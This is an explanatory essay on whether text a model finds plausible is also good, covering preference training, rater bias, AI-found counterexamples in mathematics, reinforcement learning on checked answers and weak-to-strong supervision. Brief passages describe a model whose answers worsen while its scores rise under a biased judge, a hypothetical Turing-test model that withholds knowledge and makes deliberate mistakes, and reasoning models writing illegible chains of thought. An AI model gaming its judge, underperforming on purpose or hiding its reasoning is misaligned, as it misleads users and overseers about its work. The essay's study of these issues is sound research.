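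The negative correlation therefore comes from how Tan and colleagues chose the samples. For the invented model, they built samples to cover ten bands of average log-probability, then measured the correlation among those whose average $\log p_+(y)$ was close to the expected value. In those samples, the two terms on the left of the equation add up to nearly the same total, so one has to fall when the other rises. This would happen however plausibility and reward were related in the base model.

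For Llama, the samples differed mainly in temperature. Changing the temperature changes the constant in the equation, so the equation alone doesn't predict how samples from different temperatures will compare. In the experiment, raising Llama's temperature made its answers less plausible and increased their average reward. All 50,000 plotted points come from resampling 25 sets of answers, so the evidence is less extensive than it looks.

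Tan and colleagues call the reversal between single texts and averages Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction when data are grouped. An invented example with two answers at each temperature shows how this can happen.

| | Less plausible answer | More plausible answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | log-probability −100, reward 1.0 | log-probability −50, reward 3.0 | −75, 2.0 |
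| Higher temperature | log-probability −110, reward 1.5 | log-probability −60, reward 3.5 | −85, 2.5 |

At each temperature, the more plausible answer has the higher reward. But answers produced at the higher temperature are, on average, less plausible and better rewarded. Plausibility is therefore a useful guide here for choosing between two answers produced at the same temperature, but not for choosing the temperature.

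A further test, on a model trained without a separate reward model, found a correlation of −0.97. But the researchers calculated each answer's reward from the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. This makes the result much less informative, because an answer that was improbable before training automatically gets a higher reward.

Training for reward doesn't have to make text less plausible. A model can move away from its original distribution by concentrating on answers that were already likely, as in sharpening, and the penalty discourages that too.

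### When training makes preferred answers less likely

The model in that last test learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They rearranged the formula for the ideal model to express the reward in terms of probabilities, so that a developer can train directly on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

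$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y^+)}{p(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{q(y^-)}{p(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose both start at 10%, and training reduces the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss has improved, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. The other 14.9 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared.

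This happens often. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where the lost probability goes. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out long answers and conflicts between training examples as causes. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", so the change was harmless.

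In one of the worse cases, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how similarly the model represents the two answers internally. Both answers are negative, so their negative meaning contributes little to the difference between their representations. Training increases the probability of tokens that lie in the direction of that difference, and "Yes" can be one of them.

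The same problem appeared in a more realistic task. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the training pairs contained two similar refusals, and removing the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented the decline.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds more generally that a small DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more comparisons than the current model implies it should, and less likely if it wins fewer. A good answer can therefore lose probability when the win rate the model implies for it is too high.

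These results show that a model can get better at ranking two answers while becoming less likely to write either of them. They concern an answer's probability under the model in training, which is not the same as its plausibility under a base model, so they don't show that preferred answers were implausible to begin with.

### Do raters favour typical text?

Preference training can favour better answers over plausible ones only if the judges do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and that text seems truer when it is easy to process.

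To test for this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and scored each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. An increase of 1 in average log-probability corresponded to an increase of 0.57 units of reward using one base model's scores and 0.65 using the other's. When the difference in log-probability between an answer and its rival rose from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, the answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

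However, a clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a confusing one that makes the same true claims, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

Raters' own explanations also give little sign of a bias toward familiar answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analysed the reasons raters gave for their choices in a later version of the dataset. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the qualities raters had been asked to rate, such as helpfulness and correctness. The instructions told raters to focus on substance, which may have reduced the influence of style. But a rater who finds a familiar answer more convincing may sincerely call it more correct, so these explanations are weak evidence against an unconscious bias.

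If the bias exists, RLHF will amplify it. Suppose the reward is the true reward plus $\alpha \log p(y)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal model gives

$$p_+(y) \propto p(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

When several answers are equally good, preference training produces the power distribution described in the work on sharpening, so the model shifts towards whichever answer was already most plausible. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more accurately.

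With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the power is about 1.03 for an answer of 200 tokens. Putting those values directly into the formula gives 6.7, but the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so $\alpha$ has to be divided by 200. A power of 1.03 is much smaller than the power of 4 in the mathematics experiments, but it can still matter because whole texts differ so much in probability. If one 200-token answer's log-probability averages 0.6 higher per token than another's, this power multiplies the ratio of their probabilities in the base model by about 30.

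### Fewer kinds of answer

A loss of variety after post-training fits this account. In *Verbalized Sampling*, one model was asked for a joke about coffee five times and gave the same joke every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts on which every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of replies gave the same option. On some prompts, the gap in log-probability between options was over 14, a ratio of more than a million to one, so no available temperature could have made the options equally likely. The paper traces the problem to post-training for following instructions, which may reduce variety for reasons other than raters' taste.

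*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that loss of variety isn't inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match. In some model families, the largest loss comes from fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training begins, so typicality bias in people's choices can't explain that loss.

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask a model for several answers and their probabilities. The table shows variety and quality scores on two writing tasks, averaged across models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged quality.

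| Request | Poems: variety | Poems: quality | Jokes: variety | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| A list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 82.8 |

*Verbalized Sampling* made answers much more varied with little loss of quality, although for jokes most of the added variety came simply from asking for a list. The models could evidently write less typical answers that another model rated nearly as highly as their usual ones.

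### What a biased judge hides

Developers often replace human raters with a language model because it is cheaper. If a model judge gives higher scores to text it assigns a high probability, its bias will be much like that of a person who favours the familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* provides some indirect evidence. The researchers took 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer.

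On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the choices, the base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs. On a later version of HelpSteer, where people made the choices, the range was 56.2% to 60.8%. On a set of human choices between summaries, it was only 51.6% to 56.4%. GPT-4 preferred the answer that the base models found more probable about as often as people did.

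This doesn't show that GPT-4 was biased. The researchers didn't match these pairs for correctness, and better answers may simply be more probable. They also measured probability under other models, not GPT-4. A direct test would compare equally good answers and score them with the judge's own probabilities. GPT-4 did overrate models trained to imitate ChatGPT, much as people did, because of a style that hid the models' lack of knowledge.

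A small bias can reverse a measured relationship. Suppose that on some task the true reward falls by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in average log-probability, so better answers are less plausible. If judges add 0.57 for the same increase, their ratings will rise by 0.27. A researcher relying on those ratings would conclude that plausible answers are better, and training on them would make the model's answers worse while raising its scores.

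High ratings for plausible text are therefore poor evidence that plausibility and quality go together. Researchers need a measure that the bias can't affect, such as a checked result, or at least judges known to have different tastes.

### Expert readers and fine-tuned prose

Literary prose has no checkable result, so it matters a great deal who judges it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes (Master of Fine Arts, or MFA). Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them.

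The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, along with some examples. Then, for 30 of the 50 authors, they fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
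|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| MFA readers, match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

For prompted text, experts and general readers disagreed about which writer was better. A developer who trained on the general readers' choices would have rewarded prose that the experts clearly disliked. General readers also agreed little with one another, so their average preference combines a wide range of tastes.

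The experts' preferences changed along with how artificial the text looked to software. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, MFA readers tended to prefer those that looked less artificial to the software. Cliché density and other measurable features of style explained about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, these features no longer explained a significant part of it.

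The detector's score is closer to a measure of whether text seems human than of its probability under a base model, which Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure. By the detector's score, plausibility and expert-judged quality improved together. General readers had preferred the prompted text even though the detector could easily identify it, so text didn't have to look human to seem good to them.

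Fine-tuning also changes which text a model predicts as likely. A model trained on one novelist's books predicts what that novelist would write, while a general assistant tends to produce the style its post-training rewarded. The improvement from fine-tuning is a strong example of how asking a model to write like a better author can work when its training makes clear who that author is.

The human competitors were other writers imitating the same authors, so the comparison doesn't show that the model wrote better than the authors themselves. Readers also saw only short excerpts, which don't test whether the model can sustain a plot over a whole novel.

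### Models told to act like a person

Judges in a Turing test are asked to identify the human, so they reward text that seems human. In Jones and Bergen's test, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human about twice as often when it was given a persona. The persona added no knowledge or ability, but participants found it more convincing than the model's usual assistant style.

Preference training had presumably made that assistant style more common because raters liked it, so readers can rate an answer as helpful and still recognize that no ordinary person would have written it. A model trained to pass the Turing test might learn to write casually, withhold what it knows and make occasional mistakes, none of which would help someone who wanted a correct answer. We therefore can't judge from Jones and Bergen's result how good the model's answers were.

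Imitating a particular person is harder. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models available in January 2026 to write product reviews in the style of each of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent style. The models were given a sample of each reviewer's writing. A program trained to recognize authors then measured whether each result was as close to the sample as two reviews by the same person usually are.

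Most of the models had difficulty with this, and their reviews were largely separate from the human ones in the program's measurements. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. Its score was high partly because it reused a person's words, so the score is weak evidence that it could write a new review as that person would.

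## Are new mathematical results improbable as human text?

A proof is right or wrong regardless of what its readers prefer, and a proof that settles an open problem is new. Open problems in mathematics can therefore be used to test whether a model produces good answers that it could not have copied.

Models have quickly become good at very hard math problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. But the people who wrote those problems already knew the answers. Two results from 2026 are a better test, because most experts had expected the opposite of one, and the other answered a question that had been open for 87 years.

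The published accounts of both results don't give the log-probability of either one under a base model, so plausibility here mostly means how likely mathematicians thought a claim or step was, which is only a rough substitute. Quality means correctness unless stated otherwise.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In announcing its result, OpenAI (2026) explains that points in a line give $n-1$ pairs and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs unusually often in a grid. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances one unit. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime, such as 17, gives 32 neighbours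 instead of 16.

This method gives about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, and the exponent slowly falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had given it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions.

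*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof, with comments from its nine authors. Points in a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Erdős stayed in this number system and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. This gives a high-dimensional lattice with many points one unit apart, which the proof projects onto the plane. The construction fails if some other quantities grow too fast, but number theorists already knew of number systems where these grow slowly enough.

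Most of the ingredients were therefore familiar. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

The unfamiliar step was to let the number systems grow. Sawin explains why a mathematician might not have tried this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's construction is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points in it. Any such system gives essentially Erdős's bound again, so there was no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size increase, but found the idea intimidating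 because this approach often fails after a lot of work.

People had also mostly been trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős always believed it. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. Most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the mathematicians who wrote the comments to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

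In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers later gave the problem to software that runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through repeated rounds of exploration, without internet access. After 15 rounds, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that more than one company's models could find the idea, given enough exploration.

### The Jacobian conjecture

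A polynomial map takes a point, such as $(x, y, z)$, and uses a polynomial to calculate each coordinate of a new point. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close to any point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

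On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with school algebra. Mathematicians also checked it by computer within a day, including Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

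The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the formula looks like a "massive miracle". In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) compares the number of conditions the formula must meet with the number of coefficients that can be adjusted. It uses three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, so the determinant could have terms up to degree 18. All 1,329 of the determinant's non-constant coefficients have to be zero, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concludes that brute force would be very unlikely to find the formula.

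The explanation on Tao's blog, *What's new*, makes the result seem much less miraculous. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. If a pair changes only slightly, though, one can still tell which factor was the linear one. Once one fixes how the two polynomials are scaled, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The remaining step is to find a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One choice works, but Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

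Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he explains that no component of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. The last component of Alpöge's map, $x(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$, is such a product. It reminded him of $x + x^2y$, the simplest polynomial that might play the same role in two dimensions. A known theorem rules out that polynomial in two dimensions, so he tried $x + x^2y + x^3z$ in three.

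From then on, van den Essen made what he calls the "simplest and most likely choice" at each step. For example, he assumed that the other two components were at most linear in $z$ and that certain unknown polynomials had degree at most two. The calculation ended in a quadratic equation with one solution, which gives Alpöge's map after a simple change of variables. Each choice looks natural, but van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed and roughly what it looked like. He writes that he had at first assumed his starting polynomial was too much to hope for.

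The true statement was also implausible as text, since 87 years of writing had described the conjecture as open. About two days after the announcement, the blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. Because Claude is a post-trained assistant rather than a base model, its reply is only indirect evidence about how plausible the statement was as text.

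Mathematicians were less impressed by what the counterexample taught them. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that one could check the map but it would be nice "to be able to tell a story". But according to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, one mathematician published an infinite family of counterexamples the day after the announcement, and another gave a geometric explanation three days after that.

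### A likely step at a time

Any long text is extremely improbable as a whole, so a proof's probability is a poor guide to its originality. If each token has a probability of 70%, a 10,000-token text has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵⁴⁹, whether it is a proof or a textbook chapter.

It is more useful to ask how likely a model is to write the proof's main ideas in any words. Once a mathematician has chosen an approach, much of the wording and algebra is easy to predict, so the idea is improbable mainly because of a few decisions. Suppose a proof depends on ten decisions like van den Essen's, and a specialist would make each one 30% of the time. No single decision would surprise a colleague, but the specialist would make all ten in about one of every 170,000 attempts.

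Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possibilities, so Gowers proposes a measure such as $2^k + t$, where $t$ is the time needed to complete the proof given the hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. Gowers would count this as more than one bit, even though there are only two options, because experts thought a counterexample unlikely. If they gave it a 5% chance (an invented figure), the hint would be worth $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits.

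Sawin suggested a later hint, to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the complete series of hints would be fairly short. He thinks the 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed a much longer series because it introduced several surprising ideas. He was relieved that the OpenAI model had found a disproof rather than a proof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Still, he expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.

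### How far selection can go

Measuring in bits also shows how much a model can gain by writing many answers and keeping the best. If a base model gives an answer a probability of $p$, it has to become $1/p$ times as likely before the model reliably produces it. For an answer with a probability of one in 10¹², this takes

$$\log_2 10^{12} \approx 40 \text{ bits}.$$

Choosing among $n$ samples can make any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely, so it supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A thousand samples supply at most about 10 bits, and a million at most about 20. Even with a perfect judge, finding the answer this way would take around a trillion samples.

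Selecting one step at a time takes far less computation. If an answer depends on 40 decisions in a row, each with a 50% chance of going right, the chance of getting them all right in one attempt is about one in 1.1 trillion. But if the model can tell after each decision whether it was right, and try again if not, it needs about two tries per decision, or 80 in total. AlphaGo's search found move 37 in a similar way, by trying an unlikely move and exploring it further when the results were good.

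Someone or something must still recognize a good step. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful. Choosing promising directions therefore takes mathematical judgement, which a model may have learned from human text or from later training.

The published accounts fit a search through steps better than repeated guessing at whole proofs. Shankar describes the OpenAI model going quickly through a vast range of ideas, finding the crucial one, and then working methodically towards the proof. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude used 31 million output tokens over two sessions to find a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis. If a complete attempt took 10,000 tokens, Claude could have made 3,100 independent attempts, and choosing among them would supply fewer than 12 bits of selection. If the probability of the result was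 anywhere near one in 10¹², Claude must have built on partial results.

Companies also announce successes more readily than failures, so we hear about a selected group of attempts. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. A more controlled test is the First Proof project, which Tao (2026) describes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. In its second round, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them, using models publicly available in May 2026. For seven of the problems, experts judged at least one solution to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions.

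### Training on checked answers

Training can make the right steps more likely before the search begins. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program sets the reward for each by comparing it with a known result or running it through a proof checker. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes answers more likely if their reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the answer, though developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

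As in RLHF, the model can learn only from answers it writes, so it will practically never learn from a problem it has a one in 10¹² chance of solving. But it can practise on easier problems that involve the same kinds of decisions. In the example with 40 decisions, the chance of getting them all right rises with the chance of getting each one right, as follows.

| Chance of each right decision | Chance of all 40 |
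|---|---|
| 50% | one in 1.1 trillion |
| 80% | one in 7,500 |
| 95% | 13% |

No decision has become even twice as likely. Training seems to have improved what the model could already do if we look only at the separate steps, but it seems to have added a new ability if we count solved problems.

### Does the training only sharpen?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the sharpening view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with many. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Most of the trained models' answers were also already likely under the base models, and Karan and Du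 later found the same.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. It solves 1% of the problems with one attempt each, but about 92% with 256. If the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the others, it scores 70% however many attempts it gets. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

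Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, though, when answers are easy to guess. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base models' correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if it was right and a model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

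Guessing is much less of a problem in formal theorem proving, because a program checks the whole proof. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely in this setting and neglected the rare ones. They then gave correct proofs smaller rewards the more likely they were relative to the others in their group, and the model solved more theorems when given many attempts. So at least some of the sharpening comes from the training method and is not an unavoidable result of rewarding correct answers.

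*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, provides the most striking evidence for sharpening. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for rewarding correct answers. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. The researchers point to its habit of reasoning in code, which became more frequent and usually went with correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result may reflect Qwen more than reinforcement learning in general.

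Longer training has produced conflicting results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It improved most where the original model had been weakest, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it got. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way had gained some correct solutions but lost more that the original models could reach. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to solve new kinds of puzzle while its answers to other problems become less varied.

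The new mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute. Settling it would require giving the base model the same problem and the same amount of computation. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, but its announcement doesn't compare them with a base model. If the base model's chance of solving the problem were one in 10¹², the comparison would be impractical, and it would matter little in practice whether training created the ability or made an almost inaccessible one usable.

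### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

Some methods use plausibility itself as the reward, which is useful when no program can check an answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. The reward is the probability that the model then gives to a reference answer $y^*$. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, the chance that the model answers correctly is

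$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[P(y^* \mid x, z)\right],$$

so the average reward is exactly the model's accuracy. Suppose one line of reasoning about the feathers question gives "they weigh the same" a probability of 95%, and another gives it 40%. The first earns a larger reward, even if nobody would have written it.

Plausibility and quality agree here because someone has already chosen a good answer to score. If the reference answer repeats a misconception, the same method rewards reasoning that leads to it. The method also can't be used on an open problem, because there is no known answer to score. A model trained this way on solved problems might still reason better about open ones.

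Gurung and Lapata (2025) applied a similar idea to fiction in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. Their model read a summary of a book so far and planned the next chapter. The reward measured how much the plan improved another model's prediction of the chapter the author had written. People who compared the resulting chapters preferred those from the trained planner on almost every measure. This method makes a good human text more probable, whereas the likelihood trap in GPT-2's stories arose from searching for the most probable text.

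### Reasoning that stops resembling human writing

When training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning before it need not resemble human writing. DeepSeek saw this in R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model using rewards for correct answers and a required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. This is only weak evidence that mixing languages helped a little, since adding any other goal could also have slightly reduced performance.

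*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that was hard to follow and then gave a readable answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts, its accuracy fell by about half, so the illegible parts apparently contained something useful. But among repeated attempts at the same question, those with less legible reasoning were no more likely to be correct. A model may therefore rely on the illegible text it happens to write without needing to write that way.

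Tao finds that AI-written mathematics is nearly flawless in grammar and formatting, but that it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the most original ones. A person's proof usually shows where its author struggled, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. Without these signs, a correct and fluent proof can be harder to learn from than a clumsier human one.

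There is now a lot of such text to digest. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can check them, explain them and work them into textbooks. The unit distance proof improved because it got unusual attention. The model had used many primes and an argument that Alon and colleagues call unnecessarily subtle. Sawin saw that a single prime was enough, and the nine mathematicians' complete proof is only a few pages long.

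## Does a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels copy its errors?

A model that outperforms people will have to learn from a less capable supervisor's labels on tasks where no game result or proof checker can settle which answer is right. It is then trained to predict what the supervisor would say, while its users want the right answer. In this section, an answer's plausibility means how likely the supervisor is to give it, and its quality means its correctness unless stated otherwise. The two differ wherever the supervisor is wrong, so training a model on a poor supervisor's labels directly tests which one it learns.

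### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human supervisors. For each task, they made a weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small base model on some examples with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and they trained a larger base model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels and used its accuracy as the student's ceiling.

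They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student recovers 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

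The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Plain training on the weak labels produced the following results.

| Task | What counts as correct | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | The benchmark's answer | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
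| Reward modelling | The answer that people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Nearly all the students outperformed their supervisors. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some chess students worse at finding the best move than the same model with no fine-tuning. Reward modelling gave the poorest results, although correctness there only means matching human raters, who have their own biases.

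Some changes to the training helped on particular tasks. Letting each student supervise a slightly larger one, instead of having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly, helped in chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, which raised the share of the performance gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

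### The confidence loss

The most effective change on language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which gives the student's own opinion some weight during training. Each task asks whether something is correct, and plain training pulls the student's probability towards the supervisor's. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture:

$$\text{target}(x) = (1 - \alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x).$$

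Here $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability that the answer is correct, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current probability rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student's estimate towards 30%. With an $\alpha$ of 0.75, the highest value Burns and colleagues used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, where the 1 is the student's 80% rounded up, so the student's estimate stays close to 80%. They raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero, presumably so that the student could first learn the task from the supervisor.

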